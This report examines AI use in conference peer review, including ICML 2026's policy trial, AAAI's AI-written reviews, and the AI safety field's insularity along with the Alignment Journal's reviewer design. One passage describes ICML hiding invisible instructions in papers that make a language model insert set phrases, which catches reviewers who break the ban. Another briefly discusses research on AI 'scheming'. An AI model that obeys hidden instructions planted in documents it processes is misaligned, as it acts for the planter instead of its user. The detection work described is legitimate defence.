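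Two researchers also compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked these cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Revised reviews also tended to be longer, and people rate longer reviews higher even when the extra words are useless.

Reviewers copied some of the added text directly from the software. One reviewer had complained that a paper covered only classification. The system suggested two questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review. This made the criticism more specific and gave the authors more to answer, but the reviewer may not have thought any harder about the paper.

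The trial shows that reviewers will use automated advice and that this advice makes reviews more specific. The trial provides little evidence on accuracy, because the researchers had told the system to comment on misunderstandings only when it was certain and could quote the paper, and it rarely did so. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used the system. The reviewers saw gains in efficiency but worried about fairness and accountability.

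### Allowing or banning language models at ICML 2026

By 2026 many reviewers were using language models on their own. According to its *LLM Policy*, ICML wanted to accommodate them while respecting authors who did not want a model to read their papers. It therefore ran a ban alongside a looser policy. The looser policy let reviewers use a model to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, suggest criticisms or draft the review.

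Kim and colleagues used this to run an experiment on the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy. They randomly moved a tenth to the ban and compared those papers with the rest.

| Outcome | 1,686 papers under the ban | 15,191 papers that allowed limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
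| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews, standardized | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and in the area chairs' ratings are clearly larger than chance would produce. Some reviewers of papers in the second group also worked under the ban, so Kim and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one of the two policies and looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. Reviewers who could use a model wrote 199 more characters, but their scores were almost identical and area chairs rated their reviews no better. Across the two comparisons, allowing reviewers to use a model made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer.

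The small advantage in the area chairs' ratings is doubtful because it appeared in only one of the two comparisons and halved when the researchers adjusted for length. Reviewers who had used a language model were much more positive. In a survey after the review process, 76.2% of them said it had improved their reviews, and 76.3% said it had saved them time.

Many reviewers broke the rules on language models. In the survey, 22.5% of those banned from using one admitted doing so. Among those with limited permission, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% reported using one in a way the policy explicitly forbade. Many blamed their workload or said it was unclear which uses were allowed. These figures could be too low, because the survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught and the best-rated reviewers were more likely to respond.

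The violations make the result on scores harder to interpret. In the stricter comparison, the true average difference in scores between the groups could be as large as about 0.07 points in either direction. If the policy changed the behaviour of 69% of reviewers, as the survey suggests, the effect on those who changed could be up to

$$\frac{0.07}{0.69} = 0.10 \text{ points}.$$

Pangram, a text detector, found a much smaller difference in behaviour. It classified 48.2% of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser policy. If the policy changed only this 13% of reviews, then by the same calculation the effect on each could be more than half a point. Such detectors are unreliable, especially for human text that a model has polished, so the truth could lie anywhere between these figures.

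ICML can reasonably conclude that its choice of policy made almost no difference to decisions, but not that language models make no difference to a review or that the reviews were equally accurate. Area chairs rated how good the reviews seemed, and nobody checked the reviews' claims against the papers. Among surveyed reviewers with limited permission to use language models, 40.7% had used one to check technical correctness, a potentially useful practice that neither list of rules covered.

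Area chairs received no specific guidance on language models, and 46.9% of those who answered the survey had used one. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked a model to combine the reviewers' views, which is a central part of writing a meta-review.

### Catching reviewers who broke the ban

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML also tried to detect reviewers who broke the ban. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a model and copied out the answer would submit a review containing both phrases. In tests before the deadline, most models followed such instructions more than 80% of the time.

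The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and checked each case by hand. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because each paper's designated reviewer had broken the rule. These papers belonged to 398 of the 506 people. ICML also stopped 51 of the 506 from reviewing at all, because they were caught in more than half of their reviews.

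The trap catches only careless users, because anyone who rewrote the model's answer or found the hidden text would escape it. The method was also public for almost the entire review period. The trap flagged about 1.5% of the reviews covered by the ban, far below the rate of AI use that reviewers admitted to in the survey.

Agarwal and colleagues state that they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews. ICML rejected the 497 papers to enforce an agreement, and did not claim that the papers were weak or that the deleted reviews were wrong. The enforcement may have made some reviews worse in the short run, because area chairs had to find late replacements and some punished authors may have stopped responding as reviewers.

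NeurIPS has also hidden prompts in papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes Atito, an author who found one in her own paper. She called the practice a "poor mechanism" and said it puts the blame for wider problems on reviewers. Shah, who led the ICML effort, defended the practice as "viable and feasible". In 2026, ICLR instead let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

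### Reviews written entirely by AI

AAAI, the large general AI conference, went further and used a language model to write reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system they built for its 2026 edition. It produced one review, labelled as AI-generated, for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. These reviews were added to the human ones and contained no scores or recommendations.

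The system examined each paper in five stages: problem framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, with answers on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising new points (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). The AI reviews did worse on overemphasising minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving bad suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

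Several known biases could have inflated these ratings. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Many found the AI reviews too long, and length tends to raise ratings. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. They also dislike reviewers who recommend rejection, which the AI could not do. The comparison would have been fairer if human reviewers had withheld their scores too.

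Committee members were divided about what the AI contributed. About 47% agreed that it had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. They had a language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, and a judge model checked whether each review identified the error.

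| Type of planted error | Found by a model with one simple prompt | Found by the AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

This is more direct evidence of quality than any survey, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each paper. The system's rate of 64% can't be compared directly with the human rate of one review in 79, because the two tests used different errors, and errors that one model inserts may be unusually easy for another to find. The system's test also did not count false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would find every planted error but be useless to an area chair. To compare people and AI fairly, researchers would have to give both the same papers and check all of their criticisms.

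The researchers built the system they were evaluating, and OpenAI donated the computing. But AAAI ran its reviews in 2025, and newer models probably find more errors. Kim, Lee and Lee said that same year that language models can write only superficial reviews, a view that already looks out of date. Among ICML 2026 participants, 53.9% supported trying labelled AI reviews at the conference, either for every paper or for authors who ask for one, and 29.9% opposed them.

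To study how reviewers work with a language model, NeurIPS's 2026 experiment randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no assistance, open-ended use of a model built into OpenReview, or use of the same model with structured guidance. Both the reviewer and the paper's authors must consent. Because the same person can review under different conditions, differences between reviewers should matter less than they did at ICML. The organisers also record every exchange with the model, so they do not have to rely on reviewers' memories or text detectors. However, a reviewer could still use another chatbot on a paper assigned to the no-assistance condition.

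Area chairs assess the resulting reviews without knowing which condition produced them. This prevents bias for or against AI but not the preference for longer reviews, so the experiment could repeat ICML's ambiguous result unless the researchers also check the reviews for accuracy. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a separate study at EMNLP, a language technology conference, that compares how useful and how factually correct AI-written reviews are.

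## Are papers judged by too narrow a group, and what would bring in outsiders?

Several careful reviewers can all miss the same mistake if it is common in their field. This is most likely in an insular community, whose members mainly judge one another's work. Critics have argued in detail that AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is such a community. Researchers in that field have founded a journal that tries to bring in outside reviewers.

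### How to tell whether a field is insular

Specialists in every field review each other's work to some extent, because few other people understand it. A high share of inside reviewers is therefore weak evidence that the group is too narrow. A better test is to compare the share of reviews written by insiders with the share of qualified reviewers who are insiders.

In an invented example, 200 researchers could judge experiments on whether AI systems deceive their users, and 80 of them belong to the AI safety community. If those 80 write 70% of the reviews of the community's papers, insiders review these papers

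$$\frac{0.70}{80/200} = 1.75$$

times as often as they would if editors picked competent people at random. If another 200 people, say psychologists, could also judge the experiments, the figure doubles to 3.5. If only 100 people really understand them, including all 80 insiders, it falls to 0.875, and outsiders are doing more than their share. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about who reviewed what and still disagree about whether the field is insular, because they disagree about who is competent.

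A conference could use OpenReview's records of who reviewed each paper to calculate insiders' share of the reviews, and could publish that share without naming anyone. Outsiders can't calculate it because reviewers are anonymous.

Citations are public, so they are easier to study. A community may mostly cite itself because nobody else works on its question, so a failure to cite relevant outside work is better evidence of narrowness than frequent citation within the community. An investigator could take papers that present a method as new, ask specialists in a neighbouring field for the closest earlier work, and count how many of the papers cite it.

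It also matters whether outsiders' objections are published. Suppose a statistician objects that a paper's sample is too small to support its conclusion, and the editor accepts the paper anyway. If the journal keeps its reviews confidential, readers never learn of the objection.

### The charge against AI safety

Celia Ford's 2025 article in Transformer, *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, argues that AI safety is too insular. The field grew up largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and wrote about the danger of AI systems that improve themselves. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed such concerns as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. People who shared the concerns built their own institutions, where young researchers can train, find funding and publish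 online without formal review.

Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for highly capable AI. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. Ford was therefore criticising a network that includes the outlet's main funder, which makes a whitewash less likely but also means the criticism did not come entirely from outside.

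Jobs and personal relationships overlap too. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has staff who came from companies that build such models, from Coefficient and from related organisations. It grew out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded that center and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Many researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and some share homes or date within the community. Ford's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith.

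Ford argues that in such a small world a few ideas can dominate without enough scrutiny. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the views of grantmakers and the leaders of the AI company Anthropic. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream venues and reinvented existing methods.

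Ford also quotes Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They argue that in both cases, committed researchers could easily read too much into what they saw. Most papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues want stricter research on scheming because they take the risk seriously.

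Groupthink in the safety community could exaggerate a danger, but AI companies add the opposite bias, because their vetting could hide one. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Outside reviewers might correct an exaggerated danger but not a hidden one, since they never see the papers a company holds back.

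### How much of this is evidence?

The funding figure is solid, but we can't tell how much the field depends on one donor without knowing the field's total funding. Some of the money also went to universities. The job and family ties at METR are easy to verify. They give people who might judge one another's work reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that any paper got an easy review.

Summerfield and colleagues' claim about overlapping authors can also be checked by counting names on papers. They warn that such a group may be biased. To test that, someone would have to check whether insiders draw stronger conclusions than independent researchers do from the same experiments.

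The interpretability example suggests both conformity and self-correction. Hendrycks runs a safety organisation, so the sharpest criticism came from inside the field, and Ford notes that Google DeepMind had just pulled back from some of its interpretability work. A closed community would be less likely to change course like this, although the company may have had other reasons. The complaint about reinvented methods is the most useful because a citation study could test it, though Ford's article relies on what researchers said.

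The community is also growing. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, described safety as a "super, super hot topic" in academia. This growth may not widen the range of views if the same mentors train the newcomers and the same donors pay them.

Ford documents shared funders and employers well, and relies on interviews to show how closed the community feels. The article gives no figures on missing citations, who reviews whom, or how often outsiders' objections appear in print, so the claim that insularity lets bad research through is plausible but unmeasured.

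### Why some researchers prefer to stay inside

The most common defence of skipping peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in advanced AI is like three years in other fields. ICML 2026 took three months. That is a good reason to post a preprint on the first day, but authors can still have it reviewed afterwards, so it is a weak reason to skip review.

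Safety researchers outside academia also give reasons for avoiding the usual venues that have little to do with speed. Krueger listed these in 2023: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy to write them or don't want to. The first reason is close to a description of insularity.

Choosing familiar people also takes less work. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research team, told Ford that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to check a stranger. An editor looking for reviewers has the same problem and has to check every outsider.

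Many safety researchers post their work on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. In a passage that Pablo (2022) reproduces, the Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but they thought an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. Comments can arrive within hours, and they come from whoever is most interested rather than from two or three people an editor knows. Ford agrees that the discussions are often detailed and fair-minded.

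But the readers are a selected group. To join the Alignment Forum, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. Krueger warned that some claims common on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident amateurs, so many potential critics probably never read it. Posts also get uneven attention because, unlike in peer review, no editor finds someone to read a long, technical post by an unknown author.

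Forums are better at getting objections published. Krueger criticised the community in a post on LessWrong, where the people he was criticising could read and answer it.

Defenders can also point out that conference review is a low standard. In the test described earlier, only one of 79 conference reviews found a planted flaw, and Ford accepts that review in computer science can be exceptionally bad. Without a similar test of forum posts, we can't tell whether they catch more errors than conference reviews do.

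Finally, outsiders may not understand the problems. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), written by alignment researchers, summarises the complaints that academics and alignment researchers make about each other. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Some academics consider alignment work sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to hubris. Some alignment researchers find academics slow, incremental, too impressed by credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The ILIAD organisers see substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

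A reviewer who thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy may reject a paper about controlling it without checking the proof, while one who is sure it is coming may approve a paper without checking whether the experiment had proper controls. Reviewers can make either mistake in good faith, and a panel drawn entirely from one group would tend to repeat that group's mistake.

### Two trial runs

ILIAD is a conference on the theory of alignment. About 120 people attended the first one, in Berkeley in 2024, and its organisers then arranged peer review for a volume of proceedings. They gave each author who submitted a paper two others to review, chosen at random. Reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise, and it took more than eight months to publish nine papers, which the organisers called far too slow. This weakens the argument that a small group of insiders is faster, since ICML takes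 less time to handle 24,661 papers.

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers money. A useful review earned \$200 and an excellent one \$400. Another \$100 went to a reviewer of each accepted paper for writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper that draws on the whole review discussion. With an average of 2.5 reviews at about \$300 each, a paper cost

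$$2.5 \times 300 + 100 = 850 \text{ dollars}.$$

*An alignment journal features and policies*, a 2026 plan for a permanent journal, reports the results. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to reply in the discussion after the conference. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over the abstracts, but very few did.

The trial provides little evidence on whether paying reviewers works. It had no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference deadline may have hurried the reviewers regardless of payment. When the organisers wrote up the results, they had not sent the payments or surveyed the participants. They did not report how many reviewers came from outside the field.

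The reviewer abstracts are better evidence because anyone can read them, and they include judgments that an ordinary acceptance would have hidden. Dunbar and Aaronson wrote a paper on when large random neural networks behave like random functions. Its anonymous reviewer called the main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Daniel Herrmann, reviewing a paper on decision theory, warned that its theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

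### How the Alignment Journal works

The Alignment Journal grew out of these trials. Its eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London as well as researchers from independent alignment organisations. They usually hand each paper to an action editor.

The founders chose a journal over a conference partly because they wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. They plan to find reviewers in several ways:

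- Authors may suggest names, but editors will typically invite at most one of them, a sensible limit given how much more often suggested reviewers recommend acceptance.
- The journal announces each paper that passes a first check by the editors, and any researcher can volunteer to review it or nominate someone else. The editor then judges the volunteer's expertise.
- Language models suggest candidates to the editors, who hope to find people with relevant knowledge but no links to the alignment community.

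Reviewers know who wrote the paper, but authors don't know who is reviewing it. Under the plan, the journal names the reviewers by default if it accepts the paper and keeps them anonymous if it rejects it. Authors whose paper is rejected can ask to have the discussion published if they think the review was unfair.

Each published paper comes with a reviewer abstract, which the journal now calls a review summary. The instructions used at ODYSSEY suggest 150 to 500 words on the paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work. The writer should describe specific problems rather than give an overall verdict, so that readers can judge for themselves.

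The founders expect to pay about \$500 to \$2,000 per review. As a starting point, they proposed a formula. Let $p$ be the number of pages without appendices, and $w$ the number of weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline. Let $m$ be 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, and let $a$ be 1 if the reviewer also writes the abstract and 0 if not. The payment in dollars is

$$m\,(100 + 20p) + 100\,w + 300\,a.$$

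Someone who writes an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early, and then the abstract, earns

$$2 \times (100 + 400) + 200 + 300 = 1{,}500 \text{ dollars}.$$

For this paper, an excellent rating is worth \$500, more than the reviewer could earn by handing in the report on the first day. For a five-page paper it is worth \$200, the same as finishing two weeks early. The formula therefore rewards care most for the papers that take the most work to review.

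The founders think an average of about \$3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical US research paper costs \$50,000 to \$200,000 to produce. At that price, ICML 2026 would have needed about \$74 million.

*The Alignment Journal* first invited selected authors to submit. On October 22, 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that it was open to everyone. Its homepage has listed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. Two of the papers had none. The journal is new, and the page did not show which reviewers had volunteered, so it is too early to judge the recruitment methods.

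### Would this design bring in outsiders?

Only people who hear about a paper can volunteer to review it, and the founders plan to announce submissions on the journal's website, X and the Alignment Forum. Alignment researchers read the forum, but a statistician or psychologist who could spot a weak experiment probably doesn't. The editors are more likely to reach such people by searching for reviewers themselves. When TaxoReview searched outside NeurIPS, for example, experts judged most of the reviewers it found strongly relevant.

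Volunteers may also be the author's friends. An author who has used up the one suggested place could ask a colleague to volunteer, and if there were only two reviewers, both would then be sympathetic. The founders acknowledge that volunteers are a selected group but think, without giving data, that the bias is probably much smaller than with author-suggested reviewers. Enemies can volunteer too, and the founders admit that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected. An editor could reduce both problems by asking volunteers about their ties to the authors and finding at least one reviewer independently.

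Paying reviewers creates new conflicts of interest. The founders worry that editors may pay their friends more, and that outsiders may see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. They also consider letting authors help judge the quality of reviews, which would be risky because authors tend to overrate favourable ones. If an author's opinion could double the base payment, up to \$500 of a reviewer's pay for a 20-page paper would depend on the author's goodwill.

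The fee for the abstract also gives reviewers a small reason to recommend acceptance, since only accepted papers get an abstract. If two reviewers are equally likely to write it, each earns an extra \$150 on average when the paper is accepted. The journal could remove this incentive by paying the same fee for a private summary of a rejected paper.

Some outsiders can't accept payment. The founders mention staff at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign graduate students on education visas. They plan to let these reviewers direct the payment to a charity, but concede that this is a much weaker incentive.

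Naming reviewers only after acceptance gives them a reason to check a paper properly, because their names will appear beside it. But a junior researcher who criticises a senior colleague's paper is exposed only if the journal accepts it, so the safest course is to be gentle or to make sure the paper is rejected. Editors can grant permanent anonymity in unusual cases, but a nervous reviewer would need to know this before writing the report.

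The journal requires authors to post a preprint under their own names. Its founders think trying to hide authors' identities is hopeless now that preprints are common and language models can help guess who wrote a paper. The requirement removes whatever protection anonymity gives newcomers. But reviewers from other fields may be less impressed by a famous alignment researcher because they don't recognise the name.

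A small field also has few experts without conflicts. Suppose 60 people could check a paper's argument, and 20 of them have recently worked with its authors. If 30 of the other 40 receive grants from the authors' main funder, excluding both groups would leave ten. The journal could hardly bar everyone who shares a funder, but it could disclose the tie and add one reviewer without it. Outsiders are useful here even if they notice no more than insiders do, because their income does not depend on the same donors. The journal depends on AI safety philanthropy, mainly the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the journal's 2026 plan left its conflict-of-interest policy undecided.

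The journal's scope may limit its effect more than any of these problems. It covers theoretical work and experiments that test a theoretical claim. This includes rigorous studies of misbehaviour in advanced AI models, but the journal rejects without review any test of what models can or tend to do that makes no theoretical or conceptual advance. It also rejects interpretability papers that only report findings about a model's internals, and for now it is unlikely to review cognitive science. Much of the research that Ford's critics complain about would therefore not reach its reviewers.

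If a paper is accepted, outsiders' objections could still reach readers through the reviewer abstract. Authors do not have to endorse the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewers cannot agree on the wording. The editor will try to find a compromise, which may soften the harshest criticism. Objections to rejected papers mostly stay private, though reviewers may adapt and post their own comments.

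### Other ways to bring in outsiders

**Open calls for reviewers.** SciPost Physics keeps a public list of the papers it has under review and invites any researcher to send a report. The Alignment Journal's founders call it probably the second most successful new physics journal of the past 20 years. This suggests that an open call need not ruin a journal's reputation, but it doesn't show whether volunteers write better reviews than invited reviewers or come from further outside the paper's field.

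**A reviewer from a second field.** An editor could reserve one place on each panel for someone from a neighbouring discipline. How much this helps depends on what kinds of flaws papers have. In an invented example, an insider has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw that the community tends to overlook, and an outsider has a 40% chance. For a technical flaw that takes specialist knowledge to see, the chances are 60% and 15%. If reviewers work independently, a panel of three finds each flaw this often:

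| Panel | Flaw that insiders overlook | Technical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Three insiders | 27% | 94% |
| Two insiders, one outsider | 51% | 86% |
| One insider, two outsiders | 68% | 71% |
| Three outsiders | 78% | 39% |

The first outsider raises one column by 24 percentage points and lowers the technical-flaw column by only about seven, because the two remaining insiders still catch most technical flaws. On a panel of two, which the Alignment Journal wanted for three of the four papers on its homepage, replacing an insider with an outsider raises the first column by 27 points but lowers the technical-flaw column by 18. A journal that wants outsiders should add them to a panel of specialists, if it can, rather than replace specialists with them.

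The real chances are unknown, and there is little direct evidence on mixed panels. At the first ILIAD, reviewers often worked outside their expertise, and the organisers listed this among the failures. But they had assigned those papers at random, whereas an editor who sends an experiment to a statistician chooses an outsider for a skill the paper needs.

Some venues are moving towards more specialised reviewers instead. In October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes research on AI systems that learn by trial and error, dropped its single annual deadline. It said that assigning all reviewers at once had matched them to papers by availability and not necessarily by expertise. Expert editors will now choose reviewers throughout the year. This should produce better-informed reviews, but it could make the field more insular if editors mostly ask people they know.

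The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research publicly, outside the traditional journals. This review happens after publication, so it doesn't delay a paper, and readers can see the objections whether or not the authors agree with them. It could therefore cover much of the fast-moving experimental work that the Alignment Journal turns away. But public reviewers can still be close to the authors, so someone has to choose evaluators from outside the authors' circle. The Unjournal's aims include building a system of publication and feedback for research aligned with effective altruism, the movement whose influence Ford describes.

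**Reviews by AI.** A language model has no colleagues or grants that could bias its review. The Alignment Journal lets reviewers use such models freely, and may also buy reports from a specialised service at \$30 to \$50 per paper. Reviewers would see a report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't shape their first opinion. At AAAI, AI reviews were rated better than human ones at finding technical errors, but drew complaints that they judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. They may be a cheap way to check a proof or a statistical test. They are a weaker substitute for an outsider who doubts that the research question makes sense, particularly if the model learned about the subject mainly from insiders' writing.
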